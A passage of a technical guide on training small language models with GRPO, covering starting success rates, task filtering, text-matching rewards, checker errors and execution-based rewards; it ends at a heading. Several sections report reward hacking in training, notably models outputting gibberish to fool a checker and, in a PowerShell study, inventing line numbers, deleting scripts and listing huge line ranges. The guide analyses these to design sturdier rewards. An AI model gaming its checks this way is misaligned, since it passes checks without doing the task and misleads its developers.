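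Testing the best large model the project is allowed to use, with the same tools and a procedure suited to it, costs little and may show that training is unnecessary. If that model already solves nearly everything at an acceptable price, a small model can at best match it. A conventional program is also worth testing first. Training is also unlikely to be worthwhile if requests will soon come from unfamiliar domains, or if success depends on outguessing other people, where the larger Gemma models kept their lead. If the correct answer depends partly on taste, the small model may simply learn the habits of whoever wrote the reference answers.

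## Checking that the starting model can learn from a reward

A task can suit reinforcement learning in general but still be too hard for a particular small model. If the reward only marks answers right or wrong, a model that always fails gives GRPO no learning signal, however long training runs. Sampling the model's attempts before training will usually reveal this, using a small fraction of the compute of a training run.

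### Measuring the success rate

The developer takes a few hundred tasks from the training set, has the model attempt each one many times, and scores the attempts with the program that will supply the reward. The prompt, length limit and sampling temperature (which controls how random the model's choice of tokens is) should match those used in training, because each can change the scores.

The developer needs the success rate for each task as well as the average. Suppose the average is 20%. If every task has a rate of about 20%, most groups of eight attempts will contain both successes and failures. If the model solves the same fifth of the tasks every time and never solves the others, no group will contain both, and training will achieve nothing.

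A model may be able to solve a task even if it has failed every attempt so far. After 32 failures in a row, its true success rate could still be nearly 9%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. After 256 failures, that limit falls to 1.2%. To save computing, a developer can begin with eight attempts per task and make more only on the tasks that the model failed every time.

Some zero scores have little to do with the difficulty of the task. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes models that cannot yet produce a well-formed attempt, so every attempt scores about the same, usually zero. Counting the well-formed attempts separately and reading some of the failures helps identify these cases. If the answers are right but in the wrong format, or the checking program is rejecting good answers, a better prompt or a corrected checker may be all the project needs.

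A model can reach the right answer by luck, so its successful attempts need reading too. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, checked by hand a model's correct answers to 25 school-level word problems that it solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. For 24 of them, at least one correct answer came with sound reasoning. Lucky answers are more likely when a task has only a few possible answers.

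### How often a group gives a signal

If the model solves a task with probability p, and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in a group of G attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^G. With eight attempts, this comes to 3.9% at a success rate of 0.5%, 25% at 3.5% and 83% at 20%. GRPO also needs at least one failure in the group, so the chance of a useful group is

$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

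where p^G is the chance that every attempt succeeds and (1 − p)^G the chance that every attempt fails.

| Success rate | Mixed groups, 8 attempts | Mixed groups, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3.9% | 27% |
| 3.5% | 25% | 90% |
| 20% | 83% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 83% | over 99.9% |
| 95% | 34% | 96% |
| 99% | 7.7% | 47% |

The formula is symmetric in success and failure, so a task the model solves 99% of the time produces as few mixed groups as one it solves 1% of the time. The model can also improve by only one percentage point on the easier task.

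When successes are rare, using larger groups doesn't reduce the average number of attempts needed to find one. At a success rate of 0.5%, the model makes 200 attempts for each success on average, whether they come in groups of 8 or 64. Larger groups do provide a better comparison, because each success is set against more failures on the same prompt.

Mixed groups also differ in how much they teach. In a group with n successes, Abdulsalam and colleagues show that each success has an advantage of √((G − n)/n) and each failure −√(n/(G − n)). They then take any feature that an attempt may or may not have, such as a particular reasoning step. If k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures contain the feature, the total push on it is proportional to

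$$\sqrt{n(G-n)}\left(\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}\right)$$

The bracket is the share of successes containing the feature minus the share of failures containing it. In a group of eight, the factor in front of the bracket is 4 when half the attempts succeed and 2.65 when only one does. A larger problem with a single success is that every step in it appears in 100% of the successes, so the bracket cannot be negative for any of those steps. A useless step that happened to be in that attempt therefore never becomes less likely. With three or four successes, GRPO has a better chance of separating useful steps from accidental ones.

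### Filtering tasks by success rate

Because of these calculations, developers commonly remove tasks that the model almost always or almost never solves and train on the rest. They often keep tasks with success rates between 20% and 80%. Within that range, at least 83% of groups of eight attempts will contain both successes and failures.

FriendliAI's *slmsql grpo v2*, a model card for a small model that writes SQL, gives a typical breakdown. After supervised fine-tuning but before GRPO, the developer sampled the model eight times on each of 1,367 questions. The model failed every attempt on 502 questions and passed every attempt on 184. The developer kept the 494 questions with success rates between 20% and 80% and dropped the other 187, which the model must have solved either once or seven times. During training on the filtered set, only 5 to 20% of groups had identical scores. Yet the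 accuracy of the model's queries did not improve, nor had it in an earlier run without the filter.

This is one person's project, and the cause of the failure is unclear. It does show that mixed groups are necessary but not sufficient. Microsoft's *When Does RL Actually Help Fine-Tuning?*, published in August 2026, similarly reports that room for improvement after supervised fine-tuning was not enough by itself for GRPO to help in a controlled comparison on structured outputs.

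The filter can also discard useful tasks. A task with a true success rate of 5% has a 66% chance of eight straight failures, so some of the 502 discarded questions were probably learnable. Success rates also change during training, so a task the model could not solve at the start may become useful after a few hundred updates, and a useful task may become trivial. It is better to set the unsolved tasks aside and retest them later than to delete them.

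Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used repeated measurements of the model to choose its training problems. They sampled each mathematics problem up to 256 times and recorded which attempt was the first to succeed, averaging over three repetitions. They then sorted the problems into five bands: solved at the first attempt, by the 8th, by the 32nd, by the 256th, or not at all. After each of three rounds of training, they measured again and chose a new range of problems.

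As a rule, they kept plenty of problems that the model could solve but not at the first attempt, and then favoured the harder ones. When most of the set was unsolved, they included more of the easier problems, because training on the unsolved ones alone would have produced mostly groups of attempts that all failed. A developer whose model fails most tasks may be tempted to concentrate on the failures instead.

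### What happens when the success rate is very low

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) varied the starting success rate to test its effect. The task was to produce the exact line about a box of chocolates from the film *Forrest Gump*. This has no practical use, but it let the researchers measure the success rate precisely, using 10,000 attempts per model.

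The researchers took four models from the Qwen family and made two altered versions of each. For the boosted version, they used supervised fine-tuning on film quotations, with the target line making up 20% of the examples. For the suppressed version, they reversed the training objective to make the line less likely. They then applied reinforcement learning with a sparse reward, which was 1 for producing the line, minus a penalty for extra text, and 0 otherwise. In separate runs, they used a reward based on edit distance.

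The table gives the percentage of attempts that contained the line.

| Model | Unmodified, before | After sparse reward | After edit-distance reward | Boosted, before | Boosted, after sparse reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 42.8 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | 3.52 | 99.9 | over 98 | 28.8 | 99.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.48 | 10.0 | 48.8 | 14.0 | 98.7 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.31 | 0.71 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 92.5 |

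All the suppressed versions began at 0% and stayed there with the sparse reward.

The starting rate predicts the outcome far better than model size does. The unmodified version of the largest model learned nothing because it never produced the line, but the boosted version reached 100%. The smallest model reached 92.5% when it started from 8%.

In this experiment, the sparse reward worked for models that started with a success rate of 3.5% or more and did poorly for those at 0.5% or less, but these figures are not a general threshold. Qwen2 7B made no visible progress for about 40 updates and then improved rapidly. A model with a seventh of its starting rate would probably take much longer to improve, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model had already improved twentyfold when training ended, so training for longer might have been enough. This would not help a model that never succeeds, because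 it would still have no successes to learn from.

The edit-distance reward helped the 1.7-billion-parameter model a great deal, the 1.5-billion-parameter model much less, and the 8-billion-parameter model not at all. However, the boosted 1.7-billion-parameter model produced fewer exact matches with it than with the sparse reward, probably because partial credit gave a near copy almost full marks.

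### Partial credit on a mathematics problem

Clay and colleagues repeated the comparison on a problem from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students. The problem is to count the pairs of whole numbers x and y between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factorises into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y), so either 3x = −2y, which gives 67 pairs, or 4x = 3y, which gives 51. The pair (0, 0) satisfies both equations, so the answer is 117. The obvious mistake is to count that pair twice and answer 118.

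For the dense reward, a 32-billion-parameter model read each attempt and gave credit for up to five steps:

- 0.05 for a correct approach
- 0.05 for the right relations between x and y
- 0.10 for applying the limits of −100 and 100
- 0.15 for counting at least one list correctly
- 0.25 for removing the duplicate pair

Later steps earned more to give the model a reason to continue instead of stopping at an easy partial score. An answer of 117 earned 1 and an answer of 118 earned 0.6. The researchers deducted 0.3 for repetitive reasoning that ended in a wrong answer, and 0.5 for leaving out the final answer box.

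The table shows the percentage of correct answers from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, based on 128 attempts for each figure.

| Version of the model | Before | After sparse reward | After stepwise reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 3.9 | 10.2 | 92.2 |
| Boosted | 26.6 | 85.9 | 86.7 |
| Suppressed | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Here a starting success rate of 3.9% was not enough for the sparse reward, although 3.5% had been plenty for the film quotation. The 3.9% is a rough estimate based on five successes, but the tasks also differ. A successful attempt at the quotation consists almost entirely of the words the model needs to learn, whereas a successful mathematics attempt contains hundreds of tokens, many of them irrelevant to the result, and the sparse reward reinforces them all equally. The stepwise reward could distinguish between partly correct attempts, which gave the model much more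 information to learn from.

The impressive jump from 10.2% to 92.2% was measured on a single problem, the same one the model had practised, so some of the improvement may be memorisation of the answer. However, the researchers report that its solutions took different routes from the one used to boost the other version. They also needed to know the complete solution and the most likely mistake to design the reward. A developer with thousands of different tasks will seldom know that much about each one.

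When a reward gives partial credit, a rising average may not mean that the model is learning to solve the task. The suppressed model's average reward rose to about 0.6 while its success rate stayed at zero. Clay and colleagues interpret this as the model relearning the intermediate steps. But the wrong answer 118 also receives exactly 0.6, the highest reward possible without the right answer, so the model may simply have learned to make that well-known mistake.

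### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to do something new or only makes it more reliable at what it can already do occasionally. The answer determines whether a success rate near zero is a reason for a developer to stop.

Yue and colleagues provide the best-known evidence that reinforcement learning only selects among solutions the starting model can already produce. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems, giving each model up to hundreds of attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.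 In another experiment, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share solved within 256 attempts steadily fell. Given enough attempts, the starting models could solve nearly all the problems that the trained models could.

*Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs* (Noukhovitch, 2026) reports much the same pattern for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Most of the model's improvement on the 2025 AIME came from problems it already solved fairly often before training. Most of the problems it had failed in all 32 attempts before training remained unsolved.

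*The Coverage Principle* (2025) provides theoretical support for this view. It defines coverage as the probability that a model gives to high-quality responses before any further training. According to its analysis, good coverage is necessary and sufficient for success, both in later training and in generating many answers and picking the best. The sampling test described above is a practical way to estimate coverage for a given task.

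Clay and colleagues argue that their results with dense rewards contradict Yue and colleagues, because the trained models learned behaviour that had been extremely rare. Their numbers don't really support this. A model that solves the AIME problem in 3.9% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts, which is about the trained model's success rate with a single attempt. A model that produces the film quotation 0.48% of the time has a 71% chance of producing it at least once in 256 attempts. Dense rewards made these rare successes common much more efficiently than sparse rewards did, but wherever the measured starting rate was zero, the final rate was also zero.

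Abdulsalam and colleagues have stronger evidence that training can add abilities the starting model lacks. In their symbol-rewriting puzzles, the starting model solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each problem. After GRPO, it could solve some of them within 16 attempts, although no problems from those levels had appeared in training. It solved them by combining several permitted steps into one, a shortcut that neither its earlier training nor the reward had specified.

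Their experiment with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 shows how far such learning extends. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to simplify a logic circuit one component at a time. The researchers then limited its output to 128 tokens, too few to solve larger circuits step by step. Of the 40 circuits at each of four increasing levels of difficulty, the model trained with GRPO solved 27, 20, 6 and 4. It also applied a shortcut that training had never required, and did so correctly on 7 of the 9 circuits where the shortcut was useful. It never used another shortcut, with a different structure, that would have been useful on 11 circuits.

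This result is a little less dramatic than it sounds, because the starting model might have solved many of these circuits with a higher token limit. In training, the model learned a shorter method, but that method was useful, and the starting model had hardly ever found it.

Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, reached a less optimistic conclusion after testing models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on program-writing puzzles. The models learned to combine operations during supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning preserved this ability without extending it. A handful of examples that could not be solved by a shortcut was enough, while at least ten times as many that allowed shortcuts had no effect.

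The two studies disagree about how far reinforcement learning can go, but in both, the starting model's knowledge is decisive. Abdulsalam and colleagues tested this by varying the model's earlier training. One version was trained on about as many simplifying steps as another, but fewer in succession, and it failed to develop the shortcuts. It needed practice at continuing a simplification as well as knowledge of the individual steps.

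Reinforcement learning can probably build a new ability when the model already has the component skills and can earn rewards by using them on easier tasks. Most of the training puzzles in the rewriting study were short enough to solve one step at a time, so the model could start learning from them. A model that scores zero on the hardest tasks may therefore still be worth training. If it also fails at the easier tasks and the individual steps, more reinforcement learning is unlikely to help, and the developer should change something else.

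### When success is too rare

The usual remedy is supervised fine-tuning on worked examples before reinforcement learning, often called a warm start. It gives the model some successes for the reward to reinforce, as the boosted models of Clay and colleagues illustrate. A few examples can be enough if the developer chooses them well. In each round, Cai and colleagues took ten problems that their model could barely solve and ten that were slightly too hard for it, and trained it on a stronger model's solutions. They then continued with ordinary GRPO.

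They tried this on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On average, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with reinforcement learning alone. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 test problems that the starting models had failed in all 256 attempts, but failed 38 that the starting models could solve. However, reinforcement learning alone was sometimes better. For Qwen3 8B, it gave a pass@1 of 46.2% on the largest test, compared with 34.4% for the new method.

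Some of the gains at 256 attempts may also be luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses at each problem would solve about 23% of the problems. The study changed the choice of problems and the use of worked examples together, so it is hard to know how much each contributed.

A warm start can do harm if the examples are too narrow, because the model may improve on average while losing the variety that reinforcement learning needs. *TailSFT* (2026) reports several cases in which ordinary supervised fine-tuning slightly reduced pass@16. Leaving out examples that the model had already learned well usually preserved or improved pass@16 but slightly lowered pass@1. Developers should therefore measure pass@k again after the warm start rather than automatically choosing the version with the best pass@1.

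They should also check important types of task separately. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) deliberately reduced the share of high-risk cases in the supervised examples for a diagnosis task. The model did well overall but was weak on those cases. Before starting reinforcement learning, the researchers checked whether the model could still produce the missing behaviour. Passing this check meant that training could repair the weakness, but didn't guarantee it, because the reward might reinforce other behaviour instead.

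A developer can also make the task easier at first by using shorter problems, allowing more tokens, or supplying the beginning of the answer and asking the model to finish it. Xue (2026), in *Difficulty-Aware Semantic-ID Optimization for Generative Recommendation*, supplied the beginning of the answer to a product recommender. The model identifies a product by generating a code with several levels, like a postal address that runs from country to street. After supervised fine-tuning, the right product was missing from the model's top 16 candidates for many prompts, so groups of attempts at those prompts might contain only failures.

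Xue's method finds the level at which the model's attempts usually go wrong. It then starts some attempts from a correct partial code, leaves others unaided for comparison, and gives partial credit for each correct level. This method beat ordinary GRPO on 11 of 12 measures. The help must be limited because the model eventually has to produce the whole code by itself. Xue also continued some supervised training throughout, which reduced the risk that the model would forget examples it had learned.

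A larger starting model is the simplest change, if the hardware allows it, but its success rate still needs measuring because a larger model doesn't always start with a higher rate or learn more. In the film-quotation experiment, the 8-billion-parameter model had a lower starting rate than the 1.5-billion-parameter one. Among the circuit-design models described earlier, a newer small model learned far more than an older large one. Sampling several candidate models on the same hundred tasks takes little compute compared with training the wrong one.

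If none of this produces enough successes, distillation is probably the better method. Distillation trains the small model on many of a stronger model's outputs, often including the full reasoning, and does not require the small model to succeed first. Yue and colleagues found that, unlike their models trained by reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its starting model at every number of attempts they tried. So distillation can teach the small model methods it lacked.

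Distillation requires a stronger model that can do the task, and the small model may copy that model's mistakes. Cai and colleagues add that distillation can take a large number of examples and can make the model forget other skills. A developer can reduce the mistakes by running the checking program on the stronger model's answers and keeping only the correct ones. The distilled model's success rate then shows whether reinforcement learning is still worth adding, since a model that already solves nearly every task has little left to learn from a reward.

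## Rewards that match text patterns

A reward that matches text is the easiest kind to build, because it needs no database, simulator or test suite. But it checks wording rather than correctness, so it can miss correct answers in a form the rule doesn't cover and reward wrong answers that contain the text the rule matches.

### From loose rules to strict ones

The loosest rules check only the form of the output, such as whether it contains the required tags or is valid JSON. A keyword rule gives credit if a particular word appears. A stricter rule extracts the final answer and checks its type, for example that it is a whole number. The strictest rule requires the extracted answer to match a reference answer exactly.

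Developers often add several of these rules together. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, trained models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters on GSM8K and included their reward code in the paper. They prompted the models to put reasoning between one pair of tags and a whole-number answer between another.

| Rule | What earns the points | Points |
|---|---|---|
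| Tag count | using the required tags correctly | a fraction |
| Loose format | both pairs of tags, in order | 0.5 |
| Strict format | the same, with each tag on its own line | 0.5 |
| Exact format | both pairs of tags and no other text | 1 |
| Answer type | an answer made up only of digits | 0.5 |
| Exact match | an answer identical to the reference | 2 |

A neatly formatted wrong answer can earn about half as much as a neatly formatted right one.

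Small details of such rules can have large effects. In Python, the symbol for "any character" does not match a line break unless the programmer sets an option. The printed code does not set it, so all three format rules reject any attempt whose reasoning spans multiple lines. As printed, the reward encourages the model to reason on a single line, which was probably not the intention.

### One rule and three answers

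Programmers usually write these rules as regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns. Here is a short one for extracting an answer:

`answer is (\d+)`

The pattern matches "answer is", a space, and one or more digits, which the brackets capture. The program gives a reward of 1 if the captured digits equal the reference, for example 12.

| Output | Captured | Reward | Really correct? |
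|---|---|---|---|
| `The answer is 12.` | 12 | 1 | yes |
| `The answer is £12.` | nothing | 0 | yes |
| `The answer is 12.5.` | 12 | 1 | no |

The second output is a false negative, because the pound sign comes where the rule expects a digit. The third is a false positive, because the capture stops at the decimal point. A developer could fix the third case by requiring the output to end after the number, with or without a full stop:

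`answer is (\d+)\.?$`

This version rejects 12.5, but it also rejects "The answer is 12 apples", which the original accepted. Tightening a rule to exclude wrong answers often makes it reject correct ones too.

### How often the checkers are wrong

Rule-based checkers for mathematics are much more sophisticated than this, but they still reject many correct answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular checkers on answers from a 32-billion-parameter model. Precision, the share of accepted answers that were correct, was above 99%, but recall, the share of correct answers that the checkers accepted, averaged only 86%. Recall fell to 78% on one of the harder mathematics collections and below 60% on general science questions.

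When checkers reject correct answers, the cause is often trivial. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote correct answers without changing their meaning and tested them on four checker configurations, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. For the default configuration of Math-Verify, a widely used library, spacing and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures. Just adding a full stop after the answer could cause a rejection. Real models don't produce all these variants equally often, so the figures are better for finding faults in checkers than for predicting error rates in training.

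Xin also found a false positive that an average would hide. One checker accepted any number within 0.01% of the reference, to allow for rounding. It accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more, but none when the reference was smaller.

False negatives are a problem for GRPO because they can make a mixed group of attempts appear to contain only failures. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. The usual causes of these errors were ordinary words in the answer, formatting, and differences in notation, such as an interval written as an inequality. Early in the training of a 7-billion-parameter model, the checker found no correct attempt for 50% of the prompts, compared with 35% under a more careful assessment. The model therefore learned nothing from its correct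 attempts on about 15% of prompts.

Having another language model judge whether two answers mean the same thing is an obvious remedy, but the judge can accept many wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports one comparison on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while the language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Another model-based checker in the survey was stricter, accepting only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejecting 39.2% of correct ones.

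How much harm the false positives do depends on how often the model being trained succeeds. If its success rate is p, the checker accepts a share a of wrong answers and it refuses a share b of correct ones, then

$$\text{reward precision} = \frac{p(1-b)}{p(1-b) + (1-p)\,a}$$

With the language-model judge from MATH-500, reward precision would be 91% for a model that succeeds 80% of the time. For a model that succeeds 10% of the time, precision would be 22%, so nearly four in five rewarded attempts would be wrong. A lenient checker is therefore a particularly bad choice for a small model that is still weak at its task.

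### Errors that a model can learn to cause

Gupta and Joshi conclude that a checker's error rate matters less than whether the model can learn to trigger the errors. A model cannot exploit errors that follow no pattern. In one study they cite, randomly reversing the rewards on 40% of questions lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's final score only from 75.9% to 72.0%. However, an 8-billion-parameter model from another family collapsed when 30% were reversed.

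Rules that look for a word make errors that follow a pattern. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, adding one deliberate fault at a time to an accurate checker. When the checker rejected correct answers containing a common formatting mark, the models learned to avoid the mark and eventually did about as well as they did without the fault. When it accepted any output containing "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at a lower level. When the word was "python", accuracy fell almost to zero.

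Rewarding a keyword also rewards whatever the model tends to write with it, so the two keywords had different effects. When rewarded for "Certainly!", the models began with that word and then did the sum as before. When rewarded for "python", they wrote a program and invented its output instead of doing the arithmetic, which they had been getting right.

Model-based checkers have unintended weaknesses of this kind. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter checker, which improved its accuracy on a fixed set of answers, and then used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model. After about 450 training steps, the reward suddenly rose while true accuracy fell. The model had learned to output a single "{" or a stretch of gibberish, which the checker accepted. *StudyBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this risk by computing the training reward from rules alone and using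 a language model only for the final evaluation of physics answers.

### Analysing and repairing PowerShell scripts

In *Lightweight Yet Secure*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe several rounds in which their models exploited a text-based reward and they fixed the reward. They trained small models to find and fix security problems in PowerShell scripts, which administrators use to manage Windows computers. Given a script, the model has to return a repaired script and a JSON list of faults, with the rule each fault breaks, its line number and the text of the line.

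The reference lists came from PSScriptAnalyzer, a Microsoft tool that inspects scripts without running them. GPT-4o wrote the reference repairs. The researchers compared 50 faulty scripts with GPT-4o's repairs and found that 48 repairs preserved the script's behaviour. In the other two, GPT-4o had removed the code altogether, which left nothing for the analyser to flag.

The final reward has three parts:

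- **Format.** The output must contain both sections, and the list must be valid JSON with no empty entries. Otherwise the attempt scores about −20.
- **Analysis, up to 20 points.** A reported fault counts only if its line number is exactly right and its text is at least 0.5 similar to the reference on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is based on F1, the same combination of precision and recall as in the tool-selection reward described earlier.
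- **Repair, up to 10 points.** A missing script, or one with a syntax error, scores about −10. Otherwise the score falls as the analyser finds more remaining faults. Similarity to the reference repair also counts.

Earlier versions of the reward lacked some of these checks, and the model exploited the gaps. The researchers inspected its outputs during training, stopped the run when they saw an exploit, and changed the reward.

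| What the model did | What made it pay | Change that counters it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented line numbers or script text | weak checks on location | exact line number and similar text |
| Repeated common rule keywords without finding the faulty line | credit for naming the rule | the same double check |
| Deleted most or all of the script | an empty script has no faults | penalty for a missing script, similarity to the reference repair |
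| Skipped the analysis and worked only on the repair | too small a penalty for a bad analysis | both sections compulsory |
| Listed huge ranges of lines, such as 1 to 1,300, with identical text | credit for recall alone | F1, with a penalty for duplicates |

To illustrate the last exploit, suppose a script has 1,300 lines and eight faults, and the reward is 20 points multiplied by recall. A model that lists every line finds all eight faults, so its recall is 100% and it earns 20 points. A model that reports eight faults and gets six right has a recall of 75% and earns 15. If the reward uses F1 instead of recall, the second model still earns 15, but the first earns about 0.24 because its precision is 8/1,300.

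The main experiment trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 with supervised fine-tuning on about 40,000 examples, then with reinforcement learning on 2,437 of them. The test set contained 2,000 other scripts. A pass is one run through the training examples, and all figures are percentages.

| Training | Successful repairs | Rules identified (F1) | Faults located (F1) | Scripts correctly judged secure or insecure |
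|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 77.6 | 89.1 | 90.9 | 93.4 |
| plus reinforcement learning, 1 pass | 87.0 | 83.9 | 88.8 | 89.6 |
| plus reinforcement learning, 3 passes | 88.0 | 82.6 | 86.6 | 86.8 |
| plus reinforcement learning, 5 passes | 86.6 | 85.6 | 89.9 | 91.8 |

Reinforcement learning alone failed. The average reward soon fell to the format penalty and stayed there. GRPO learns from differences in reward between attempts in a group, so it gets no useful signal if every attempt scores −20. When the researchers put an example of the format in the prompt, the model sometimes copied it word for word or filled the fields with nonsense. They stopped the run early and did not test the resulting model.

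Adding reinforcement learning to supervised fine-tuning improved repairs by 9 to 10 points. That brought the small model level with an 8-billion-parameter version that had only supervised fine-tuning, at 87.8%. The analysis had less room to improve and got slightly worse, even though it counted twice as much as the repair in the reward. The double check rewards the right line and text more directly than the right rule, which may be why rule identification had fallen by 3.5 points after five passes and fault location by only 1.0.

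The repair figures need some caution because neither the score nor the reward tests whether a script still does its job. Both use PSScriptAnalyzer, and a repair counts as successful if the tool raises no more warnings or errors. The researchers report fewer deleted scripts as the reward improved, but a repair that drops one faulty line could still pass.

The small model comfortably beat GPT-4o, which is much older than today's best models and repaired 54.8% of the scripts unaided. When given the analyser's report, GPT-4o repaired 93.5%. The analyser is free, so a developer could reasonably run it first and train a small model only to make the repairs.

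### What a format reward teaches

Format rewards work quickly because even a weak model can usually produce the right tags some of the time. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on GSM8K with two rewards for format and one for the answer. An attempt with no tags scores −6.5. Correct tags raise the score by 10 points, to 3.5, even if the answer is badly wrong, and a right answer adds only another 4.5, for a total of 8.

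Once every attempt in a group has the tags, they all earn the same format points, and those points no longer affect the update. The model can then improve only through the other parts of the reward.

With these three rewards, the model answered 43.8% of test questions correctly. Ahmadi and colleagues then had a larger model write 50 more rewards and tried each one alongside the original three. Most of the resulting models nearly always gave a formatted answer but were often wrong. The best addition awarded up to 3 points for reasoning of three or more lines, and accuracy rose to 64.9%.

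That reward also checks only form, but it encourages the model to work through the problem, and the answer reward still favours attempts that end correctly. The model does not seem to have padded its reasoning with empty lines, since its correct answers contained more lines of reasoning and more arithmetic than its wrong ones. The size of the gain is less certain, because the researchers chose the best rewards by their scores on the test questions, which inflates those scores. They also counted an answer outside the proper tags as wrong, so some of the improvement may come from better formatting.

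A rise in accuracy does not prove that the model learned what the reward was meant to teach. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Models from other families gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but training with only a format reward is a useful control. If it produces most of the improvement, the answer check adds little.

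### When matching text is enough

Text matching works best when there is one right answer and few ways to write it. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) compared simple rules with a GPT-5 judge on questions with whole-number answers. When the rules found an answer, the two agreed 99.31% of the time, but the rules found one in only 74.1% of outputs. Training can largely fix this, because the model learns to put its answer in the right place when answers elsewhere earn no reward.

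Rule-based checkers generally work well for numerical answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared rewards from rule-based and model-based checkers and found that a strong model-based checker became important for answers that were harder to verify, such as complex mathematical expressions.

Fixed labels are just as easy to match. In *Mathematical Framework for Custom Reward Functions in Job Application Evaluation*, Jain, Singhvi and colleagues (2025) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model to mark artificially generated job applications as selected or rejected. Adding GRPO to supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy from 89.4% to 91.4%, or only about two more correct out of 104 test applications. In earlier runs, harsh penalties had made the model too likely to reject applications.

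Reading even a small sample of rejected attempts before training can expose a faulty rule. Xu and colleagues found that 38.5% of rejections were mistaken. At that rate, a sample of 20 would include about eight correct answers. Removing stray spaces and punctuation before the comparison may fix much of the problem.

If correct answers still vary too much for rules to recognise, a model-based checker can recheck the answers that the rules reject. Huang and colleagues found that this raised average accuracy by 2.3 points over rules alone and lengthened training by about a quarter. A checker that gives its verdict directly is safer than one that writes out its reasoning first, because it was much harder to fool in their tests and showed no sign of being exploited during training.

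Text matching is a poor main reward for tasks with many valid answers, such as writing a summary, a program or a database query. Requiring a match with a single reference penalises every other good answer, while a looser rule also rewards bad ones. Similarity to the reference was reasonable for the PowerShell repairs because most good repairs change only a line or two. Two correct programs for the same task may share almost no lines, so it makes more sense to run them and compare what they do.

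## Rewards that run the output and check the result

An execution-output reward scores a program or query by what happens when it runs, so the model can write it in any form that works. This avoids most of the false negatives that text matching produces. But the developer needs a safe place to run the code and a trustworthy result to compare its output with. The reward can still produce false positives, because a wrong program sometimes gives the right result.

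### From output to score

Scoring an attempt takes four steps:

1. **Extract the code.** The prompt tells the model to put its program between fixed tags, and the scoring program takes whatever lies between them. This step still matches text, so a badly written rule can reject a good program here.
2. **Run it in a sandbox.** A sandbox is an isolated environment with limited memory and no access to the network or to other files. A half-trained model may write code that deletes files or fills the disk, so running it directly on the training machine is risky. A time limit stops programs that would never finish.
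3. **Compare the result.** For a database query, the scoring program compares the table it returns with the table from a reference query. For a function, it usually runs a set of tests, each of which supplies an input and checks the output.
4. **Return a score.** The simplest score is 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. Some developers use the share of tests passed.

*Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu and Choi, 2026) compares the results of database queries with a reference in one of three ways, depending on the question. For most questions, the comparison ignores the order of the rows. If the question asks for a ranking, the rows must be in the same order as the reference. If it asks for any two papers by an author, any two rows from the full list count as correct.

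Running code also takes much longer than matching text. Zhu and Choi score 64 questions with 16 attempts each in every training step, or 1,024 attempts, and a query may run for up to 30 seconds. If every attempt ran one query for the full 30 seconds, the queries would take eight and a half hours in sequence, or about five minutes with 100 running in parallel. Most queries finish far sooner, but the developer has to build a system that can handle the slow ones.

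### A Prolog interpreter as the judge

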